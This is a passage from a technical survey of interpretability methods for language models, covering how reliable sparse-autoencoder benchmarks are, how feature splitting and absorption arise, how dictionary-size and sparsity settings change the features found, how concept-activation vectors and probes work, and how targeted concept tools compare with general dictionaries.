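The best test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few features can identify a known concept. With five features, the average score was 0.800 and s was 0.002, so differences of at least 0.008 are reliable. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only the probe for that category gets worse. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, almost as large as the score. For automated descriptions, the smallest reliable difference was 0.016, but this applies to an average over many features. Scores for individual features are much less stable.

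Another problem, besides noise, was that when researchers switched off 500 features, scores fell as SAEs trained. This happened on both TPP and a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). SCR starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and tests whether switching off the features for gender corrects it. Taken literally, the falling scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

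Chanin also used artificial data with known features, which made it possible to build a perfect SAE. On SCR's usual setting, this SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The remaining tests could separate very different designs but were poor at separating the small variations that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that clearly exceeded chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. A published improvement that rests on a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

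Another problem is that weak baselines can score well. When a probe could use five features, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built with frozen random parts scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. In the audit, Chanin could not check automated descriptions against known features, because artificial data has no words to describe, and tracked SAEs during training on only one language model.

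### When a repeatable reading is wrong

A reading is valid if it tracks the property it is named for. Repeatability isn't enough, because an arbitrary calculation on an SAE's features could give the same result every time without measuring the SAE's quality. To test validity, researchers have to separately change the named property and the other properties the reading is likely to track instead.

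*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a direction that seemed to represent whether things had gone well or badly for a model. Language models moved through a maze described in text, where a wind carried them to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message announced the destination three moves earlier. The direction was the average activation after good outcomes minus the average after bad ones.

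The direction still separated good outcomes from bad ones when the wording changed. When it was fitted on reports such as "+15" and tested on full sentences, it kept at least 87% of this ability, measured as how far the chance of ranking a good outcome above a bad one exceeded 0.5.

They then fitted the direction on announced winds and tested it on unannounced ones, with the same numerical report afterwards. For Qwen3-4B, the chance of a correct ranking fell from 0.830 to 0.580, so the share that remained was

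(0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) = 0.24.

Across the models, the share ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. In another test on Qwen3-4B, the researchers swapped the good and bad announcements in recorded runs and left the later events unchanged. This reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the sentence that said where the model landed had little effect. The reading therefore depended heavily on what the model had been told to expect.

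The direction also influenced behaviour. Adding it changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight other directions of the same size. But two identical outcomes can give different readings if the model expected only one of them. Someone who had tried only new wordings and steering could easily have missed this and concluded that the direction measured how good the outcome was. Some theories of emotion, in which expectations affect how good or bad an event feels, predict such a difference in readings. The experiment shows that the direction does not track the outcome alone, but not whether one of those theories describes it better.

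## How fineness and sparsity settings change what is found

Raising a probe's alarm threshold predictably reduces the number of alarms, and users can measure on labelled examples how many false alarms disappear and how many real cases the probe now misses. A tool is adjustable if users can predict and measure the effect of changing every setting that matters. Any other setting is a hidden source of error, because somebody chose its value and the readings depend on that choice in ways the user can't see.

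Most people who use an SAE download one that somebody else trained, so they inherit its settings: how many features the dictionary has, how many may be active at once, and which layer the SAE reads. It is only partly true that a larger dictionary shows the same concepts in more detail, or that a stricter limit on active features gives a shorter list of the most important ones.

### Splitting and absorption

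Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded plain text. This is called feature splitting, and it is quite similar to seeing finer detail when a microscope's magnification is raised. But someone who switches off only one of the three features to test whether the model relies on base64 will underestimate the effect, because the other two still work.

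Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using the first letters of words. They trained probes to recognize a letter from the best SAE feature, then from the best two. Adding the second feature made little difference for N but raised the F₁ score sharply for L, so the concept "begins with L" had split. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

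Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a direction k, both of length one and at right angles. On the word "snake", the activation is s + k. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| | Active features | Sum of strengths | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features s and k, each at strength 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged feature (s + k)/√2 at strength √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

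The reconstructions are equally good, but the merged feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty and frees a place under a TopK limit. Training therefore favors an SAE in which "begins with S" fires on "sand" and "sun" but not on "snake". Someone who looks only at the feature's examples won't see the gap, because every word on which it fires does begin with S.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature therefore doesn't mean the information is absent. Switching off the merged feature is also less precise than its label suggests, because it removes information about spelling as well as about the snake.

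Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. This fits the calculation, because a larger dictionary has room for more specific features like "snake", and a stricter limit on active features makes it more useful to save one. So the settings that should make features clearer also make general features miss more of the cases they should cover.

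### Whether any size gives the basic units

If features eventually stopped splitting, researchers could enlarge the dictionary until they had the model's basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

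To test completeness, they took eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature carries something the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the feature should replace its counterpart instead. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, so a small dictionary leaves out some concepts entirely and blurs others.

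Large dictionaries have a different problem: they can learn combinations of features in place of the simpler features themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours these nine features, although they add no information.

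To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It split the "Albert Einstein" feature into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

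The parts are clearly related to the whole, but they explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" may lie outside them. The experiment also can't show whether the model itself assembles "Einstein" from these parts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model builds its activations from basic features, then larger SAEs with a suitable number of active features recover more of those basic features, starting with the most common. Features found by a small SAE should also appear in all larger ones. General features that disappear through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

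They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Roughly 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. In three hierarchies, including one of biological species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes. However, some general features faded and then returned as SAE size increased.

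The disagreement depends partly on how concepts combine. In the example with colours and shapes, each colour or shape is either present or absent, so one direction can stand for all blue squares. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that the strengths of concepts vary independently. An activation with three parts blue to one part square then points in a different direction from one with equal parts. Separate features for blue and square cover every such mixture exactly, which no finite list of merged features can do. The assumption that better fits a real model may vary from concept to concept.

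A feature that survives in larger dictionaries could still be a stable combination of simpler ones, so the 70% figure is better evidence that features persist than that they are indivisible. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a chatbot's token-by-token activations, where most safety researchers would use an SAE. Someone choosing a dictionary still can't assume that the largest one contains everything the smaller ones do.

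### Nested dictionaries

One response is to learn coarse and fine features together. In the nested or Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and others named after the Russian dolls, the features have a fixed order, and several groups of different sizes all start from the first feature. With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for instance, the first 1,000 features must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000. The loss adds up the errors:

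L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. A limit on active features keeps the result sparse.

The snake example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose "begins with S" is in the smallest group, which has no room for "snake". If the S feature fires on "snake", the smallest group's error is ‖k‖² = 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is now higher, at ‖s + k‖² = 2. Once the S feature fires, the larger groups do best with a pure "snake" feature, because a merged one would count the S twice.

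*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) compares a nested SAE for Gemma-2-2B with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE that has almost the same number of active features. The nested SAE had a lower absorption score (0.016 against 0.035) but explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (84.0% against 85.9%). The two detected known concepts equally well. For users who care about general features, the small loss in explained variance seems acceptable.

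This trade-off may be avoidable. Chen and colleagues' design, which controls how often each feature fires, had an absorption score of 0.004 and explained 90.2% of the variance. However, they trained that SAE themselves and took the SAEs they compared it with from a public benchmark, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

Nesting also adds a setting, the list of group sizes. The smallest group is effectively a small SAE, and small SAEs tend to mix concepts that often occur together. Low absorption also doesn't guarantee correct features. When Korznikov and colleagues trained several designs on artificial data with known features, the nested SAE explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

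### How many features may be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right number of active features, and that an SAE with a different number learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice, plotting it against reconstruction error and preferring the design with the lower curve.

When the limit on features per text is too strict, an SAE can learn a feature that mixes two concepts. Suppose the direction for coffee is (1, 0), the direction for prices is (0, 1), half of the texts about coffee also mention prices, and the SAE may use only one feature per text. A pure coffee feature has an error of 0 on texts about coffee alone and 1 on texts about both, for an average of 0.5. A feature tilted to (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.8 on texts about coffee alone, with an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and a score of 1.4 on texts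 about both, with an error of 2 − 1.4² = 0.04. Its average error is 0.2, so minimizing the average error favors the tilted feature. This feature would probably still be labeled "coffee", but it would also respond to prices.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing on a larger scale, using artificial data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. An SAE limited to 5 learned only mixtures of the true features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same limit. Anyone choosing between these two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. In a smaller test, they started training from the correct features, and a limit slightly too low (1.8 instead of 2) still moved the SAE away from them.

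When two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for each wrongly picks up a negative amount of the other. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with SAE features often works poorly, since adding one feature also adds or subtracts many others.

Nobody knows how many SAE features should be active per token in a real model, but testing how well features detect known concepts can help estimate the number. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, small groups of features detected known concepts best when about 200 features were active per token, at the layers tested. Many public SAEs allow fewer than 100.

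Allowing too many causes errors as well. Chen and colleagues made artificial data from 128 features, with 3 active in half of the examples and 20 in the other half. They counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had at least a given cosine similarity with it:

| Active features allowed (TopK) | Recovered at 0.8 or more | Recovered at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 98.4% |
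| 30 | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 23.4% |

Nearly all of the fall from 98.4% to 23.4% happens between 20 and 30. The middle column shows that the SAE still had a roughly correct direction for almost every feature. A similarity of 0.9 allows an angle of 26 degrees and 0.8 allows 37, so most of the learned directions were tilted rather than missing. That would matter a lot for steering and perhaps little for a rough search. Chen and colleagues' own design recovered every feature when its range of firing rates was suitable, but only 3.9% at the stricter level when the range was wrong, so it is also sensitive to a setting, though a different one.

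In a separate artificial test, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports perfect recovery with 4 active features but a recovery score of 0.11 with 13, even though the reconstruction error fell by a factor of about 34. So reconstruction error can be misleading whether the number of active features is too low or too high.

If the right number of active features is uncertain, setting the limit slightly high seems safer. In tests reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), recovery was best when the limit matched the true number, 8, and fell more gradually when the limit was too high than when it was too low. They suggest erring upwards by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an SAE that started training with too many active features and tightened to the right number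 ended up with the correct features, while one that started with too few never fully recovered.

Allowing more features to be active at once can make individual features less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took texts on which a feature fired, reworded them without changing the meaning, and counted how often the feature still fired. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three limits on the number of active features. Rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) still fired on an average of 65% of the reworded texts when the limit was 32, 59% when it was 64 and 50% when it was 128, even though reconstruction improved as the limit rose. Dictionary size changed the average by less than 2 percentage points.

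Features disappear after rewording because of the cutoff on how many can be active. With a limit of 128, the 128th-ranked feature stays active and the 129th does not, even if their scores are almost equal. Scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of examples with a limit of 128, but in only 10% with a limit of 32. Features nearest the cutoff disappeared after rewording in 94% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained an SAE to keep its active features ranked above their closest competitors after rewording, the survival rate of rare features rose by almost 9 percentage points.

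The two studies examined different faults, so this result need not contradict the advice to allow more active features. Too strict a limit corrupts the directions themselves. A looser limit adds weaker responses to the list, and these are easier to dislodge, so part of the decline may come from features that a limit of 32 would have left out. A user could keep the looser limit and distrust any feature close to the cutoff. Some of the lost features may also have switched off correctly, because a feature that tracks a particular wording should switch off when that wording changes.

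### The layer that the tool reads

Changing the layer changes what is being studied, so it can't be used to adjust the level of detail. Ronge and colleagues examined two coffee features from the same model. The one in layer 18 responded to the drink, while the one in layer 29 responded to a run of letters. An SAE trained on one layer can't be moved to another, and feature 500 in one layer's SAE has no connection with feature 500 in the next layer's.

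The place of measurement within a layer also matters. Because the residual stream is a running total, a concept can be present in it at layer 20 even if no component of layer 20 computed it. Looking in the residual stream could therefore reveal whether the model has some information, but finding out where that information came from requires comparing the outputs of components.

The other settings also need rechecking at each layer. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, a feature's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would disappear after rewording, but less accurately at layers 8 to 11 than at layer 4, so the distance is a less reliable warning sign in later layers.

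### The shapes that each design assumes

The rule that switches features on and off also limits which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the region of activation space in which a feature fires. It compares ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| Design | A feature fires if its score is | What this assumes about concepts |
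|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | above a threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | among the k highest | Concepts point in different directions, and all need the same number of features |

Suppose a model places cold, mild and hot weather in order along a line. A single threshold can separate hot or cold from the rest, but it can't pick out mild, so a ReLU SAE can't have a clean feature for mild, however large its dictionary. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active features, which allows more flexible boundaries, but only between concepts that differ in direction. It also gives every input the same number of active features, even though some concepts may need more features than others. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that handles both difficulties, and it found concepts the others missed. Their design also makes assumptions, and they don't expect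 any design to suit every concept.

Some concepts form curves. In language models, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, so no single direction represents the day of the week. If the seven days were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 51 degrees apart, and a feature aimed exactly at Wednesday would score 62% as high on Tuesday and Thursday as on Wednesday.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for age, temperature, colour and days of the week in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

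An SAE can represent such a curve in two useful ways. A small group of features can cover it jointly, so that their relative strengths give the position on the curve and no single feature represents a particular day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Or the features can tile the curve, each responding to one stretch of it. A list of features for Monday, Tuesday and so on is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the days form a circle.

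In artificial data with known curves, SAEs captured the curves best when the sparsity setting allowed about 4 active features. With a stricter limit, the SAE shattered each curve across features that it also used for unrelated curves. With a looser limit, many redundant features fired at every point and none was specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. SAEs trained on real models mostly showed a mixture of capture and tiling that resembled dilution.

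This gives another explanation for splitting, since a larger dictionary can cut a curve into shorter pieces without finding any new concept. Steering with a feature that covers only one piece can also push an activation off the curve, into a region that the model's activations don't normally occupy. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features instead. In artificial data, they recovered whole curves by analyzing which features fire together and which exclude each other.

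### Checking a setting before relying on it

A user first needs evidence, other than the reconstruction error, of which side the setting errs on. For sparsity, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that doesn't require labelled examples. Mixed features share ingredients, so their directions overlap more. The check is therefore the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of features:

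c = average of |cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)|.

In artificial data, c was lowest at the correct number of active features. It had a clear minimum in Llama-3.2-1B, but at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it stayed low over a wide range. So c can show that a limit on active features is far too strict, but it can't identify the best limit precisely, and using it requires training several SAEs. JumpReLU may need less precise tuning, because a wide range of penalties in the artificial data led to roughly the correct number of active features.

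People who can't train SAEs can still compare them using Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma, which includes SEAs of different sizes and sparsity levels. They can repeat an analysis on several SAEs and see whether the conclusion changes. A finding such as "the model recognizes the language of the prompt" should still hold with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, even if three features replace one. A finding that appears at only one setting may reflect the SAE more than the model.

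Claims that something is absent need a further check, because a feature can be missing due to a small dictionary, absorption, a curve cut into pieces, or training texts that rarely mention the concept. If the user can name the concept, a probe trained directly on the activations avoids the first three problems. Steering strengths also don't carry over between SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that feature directions can have different lengths in different dictionaries, so a strength of 5 may change the activations slightly with one SAE and drastically with another.

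## Directing a tool at a chosen concept

Even a well-tuned dictionary may have no feature for the concept a user cares about. Targeting gets around this problem because the user chooses the concept, or at least the subject area, before the tool reads anything. Methods differ in how much the user has to specify:

| What the user supplies | Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary SAE | Thousands of features without names |
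| A few texts from a subject area | SAE with specialised training data | Features for that area, also without names |
| The concept's name | Direction made from a phrase | One score |
| Examples with and without the concept | Probe, difference of means or concept vector | One score |
| A list of concepts and a label for each one on every training example | SAE with reserved entries | A dictionary with a place for each concept |

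### Labelled examples

Suppose that activations have two entries. A user has two texts about coffee, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two texts about other things, with activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts one group's average from the other's:

(2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0).

On this direction, the coffee texts score 1 and 3 and the others score 0 and 2, so no threshold separates the two groups. A linear probe instead learns the weights that best separate them. Here it would learn the direction (1, −1), on which both coffee texts score 1 and both others score 0.

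The second entry has the same average in both groups, so on its own it doesn't help distinguish coffee texts from other texts. It still helps the probe because both entries rise and fall together for some unrelated reason, such as the length of the text, and subtracting the second from the first cancels this variation. That makes the probe a better detector but possibly a worse tool for steering, because adding (1, −1) to an activation lowers its second entry, although coffee texts don't have a lower second entry on average than other texts.

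Concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for image classifiers, are probe directions scaled to length one. To get a vector for "stripes", the user trains a linear classifier to tell images of stripes from random images. The accompanying method, TCAV, then measures whether stripes matter for a class such as "zebra". For each zebra image, it calculates

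S = g · v,

where v is the concept vector and g lists how strongly the zebra score responds to each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is above zero. If v = (0.71, −0.71) and g = (2, 1), then S = 0.71 and the image counts in favour of stripes. An image with S = 0.0001 counts just as much, which is why *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces these yes-or-no votes with smooth scores.

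### What a probe's accuracy proves

The main weakness of these methods is that a probe can find a concept the model represents but doesn't use, or learn something that only correlates with the concept. A flexible probe can also memorise its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for memorising. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, using 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for verbs, it counted as a verb in every sentence. Nothing about language could help a probe predict these tags, so it had to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

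| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the larger network can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is being read.

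Selectivity depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which prompts the model, got 74.5% on a control task. It would have been the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A probe may rely on a cue that accompanies the chosen concept, and random tags don't reveal this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found such a cue in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An SAE feature that fired mainly on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, meaning an 82% chance of ranking a random AI text above a random human one. An ordinary probe trained on the same data also responded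 most strongly to punctuation, so the label "written by AI" would have misdescribed what it measured.

If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it when copied into an attempt to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. At the main layers studied, all 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain the results, but other cues that weren't controlled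 for still could.

None of these checks shows that the model also uses the concept, which takes a separate test.

### How the example images change the explanation

TCAV produces a score even if the concept images have nothing in common, so its inventors proposed training the vector many times, typically 500, with a different random set of comparison images each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a common variant, in which researchers also train vectors to separate one random set from another and check whether the concept's scores differ from the scores from these random vectors.

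*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered, because it underestimated how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Suppose that scores have a spread of 0.1 across 500 runs. The standard error of their average is then 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.51 counts as significantly different from 0.5. But all 500 runs use the same concept images, so a fluke in those images affects every run. The paper's alternative is to shuffle the labels that mark which images show the concept, train vectors on them, and check whether the real vector stands out from these. This reduced the false positive rate to 0%.

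A vector that passes can still depend on which examples of the concept the user happened to have. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two public collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, whose objects people had labelled. They first used a simple regression to find the labelled concepts that best predicted the classifier's output. For the class "hockey arena", the explanation from ADE20k included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while the one from Pascal consisted of "plaything" and "road".

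Concept vectors had the same problem. For 32 concepts, the vectors from each collection detected their own concept well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, or an angle of 85 degrees, so moving an activation along one would barely change its score on the other. In the coffee example, (1, 0) and (1, −1) also both give coffee texts a higher average score, although they are 45 degrees apart. When vectors have hundreds of entries, many more directions can do this.

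Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some of the difference may also be sampling noise, since *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that TCAV results can change depending on which random images are used for comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, which is sensible but hard to do when the developer hasn't published that data.

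They also give a reason to doubt that the classifier used the concepts in its explanations. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Each of these was harder for simple classifiers to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom" itself. If a bathroom is easier to recognise than a toilet, the model probably didn't recognise the bathroom by first finding the toilet. The comparison is rough, since the concepts and the scenes came from different photo collections.

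### Training data that exposes rare concepts

Users who can't label a concept may still know roughly where to look for it. An SAE trained on general text tends to miss rare concepts because they contribute little to its average error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that an SAE could need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

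To build their specialised SAEs, the researchers start with a small sample of text on the subject. They use a search program to find similar texts in a large general collection, then continue training an existing SAE on those texts. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. Training repeatedly on the sample itself made the SAE worse on physics texts of a different kind.

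To give rare concepts more weight within the subject, they can also replace the average loss with a "tilted" loss:

Lₜ = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss)).

Suppose four texts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, but the tilted loss is 3.67 for t = 1 and 4.86 for t = 10, close to the highest of the four losses. Training on the tilted loss therefore concentrates on the texts that the SAE handles worst. Muhamed and colleagues say that this training finds more of the rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

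They tested a specialised SAE, without the tilted loss, on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. The classifier was trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by recognising gender. They gave the search program five biographies as a guide, trained the SAEs on 8 million tokens of similar text, and switched off the features that carried gender. They report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the worst-served group. However, they used labelled data in which gender and profession were independent to choose which features to switch off. A user without such labels would have had to recognise the useful features among those the SAE had learned.

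In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) also found that narrower training data helps. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something away, so the next word should be the other person's name. With SAEs trained only on such sentences, they could change the names in the model's computation by editing fewer features than with SAEs trained on general text. But these SAEs often learned only the stronger of two properties that mattered for the task, so choosing the data makes a feature for the concept more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Both kinds of SAE also did worse than a dictionary they built from labels for the names and their order.

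### Dictionary entries fixed in advance

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines such a labelled dictionary with an ordinary one for image classifiers. The user lists concepts such as "beard" and "eyes", and other AI models label whether each appears in an image and where. One part of the tool learns to predict these labels from the classifier's activations and to rebuild the activations from them. Free features, trained like those of an ordinary SAE, then account for the rest of the activations.

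Ding and colleagues tested whether entries for facial concepts contained unrelated information by comparing how well the entries reconstructed the face and the background. At the three layers tested, the error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as high for the background as for the face. The ratio was about 1 for an earlier design, whose labels recorded only whether a concept was present. The location labels clearly helped, but the test can't show whether the "beard" entry contains only beards, because most of what it might wrongly include is also on the face.

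El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, reserved a block of ten numbers for each concept in the text prompts of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. A block is zero when its concept is absent and takes the same learned values whenever the concept is present. The researchers trained these values and a decoder on about 1,500 prompts. They could replace the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block, even in combinations that the training prompts never included. Hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, but other details sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case.

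Reserving an entry for a concept doesn't guarantee that the entry will represent only that concept. If every training prompt with a gun also mentions a street, the decoder always receives the two blocks together. The "gun" block could then contain part of the street information without making reconstruction any worse. Users therefore need examples in which the concepts occur separately, as they do for a probe.

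### A concept given as text

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, can look for a concept when given only its name. Their method, Concept Lens, turns a phrase such as "black hole" into a direction in three steps:

1. They put the phrase into a fixed text that tells the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France.
2. They record the activations on the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual values and take a weighted average. The sentence is always the same, so what remains should mostly reflect the phrase.
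3. They convert the result to the layer under study and measure how closely it matches the direction of the activation there.

The researchers tested this on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 unfinished facts that each require an unstated intermediate concept. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". When the researchers included the right phrase among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of the facts, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the tool had to generate the candidates itself, the figure was 23.1–61.9%. These figures count a top-ten rank at any of several layers as a success, so a user who reads only one layer should expect lower figures. A rank also only compares a phrase with other candidates, so a user who wants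 an alarm would still have to set a threshold.

Naming a concept takes much less effort than labelling examples of it, but it gives the user less control over how the concept is defined. The direction reflects whatever the model associates with the name, which for a word like "fair" may differ from what the user means.

### What nobody asked about

A targeted tool gives no information about concepts outside its target. If a company's filter has only a probe for biological weapons, a message it doesn't flag may still be harmful in other ways.

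Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction, and it named Noor as the youngest in both. When Concept Lens proposed its own candidate concepts, it listed "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. A user who had asked only about ages might not have learned that the model had represented the contradiction.

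Users can easily add more probes without retraining the old ones, but somebody has to think of each concept first. SAEs have the advantage of not needing the concepts to be chosen in advance.

### Comparing targeted tools with general dictionaries

Kantamneni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison for detection, using 113 datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were small classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between examples with and without the concept. They compared these with five standard methods trained on the original activations. They imagined a user who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved this user's results on new data.

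With plenty of data, the user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, although the researchers had expected them to help more in these settings. One feature for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

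The choice of baseline could easily have reversed this conclusion. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

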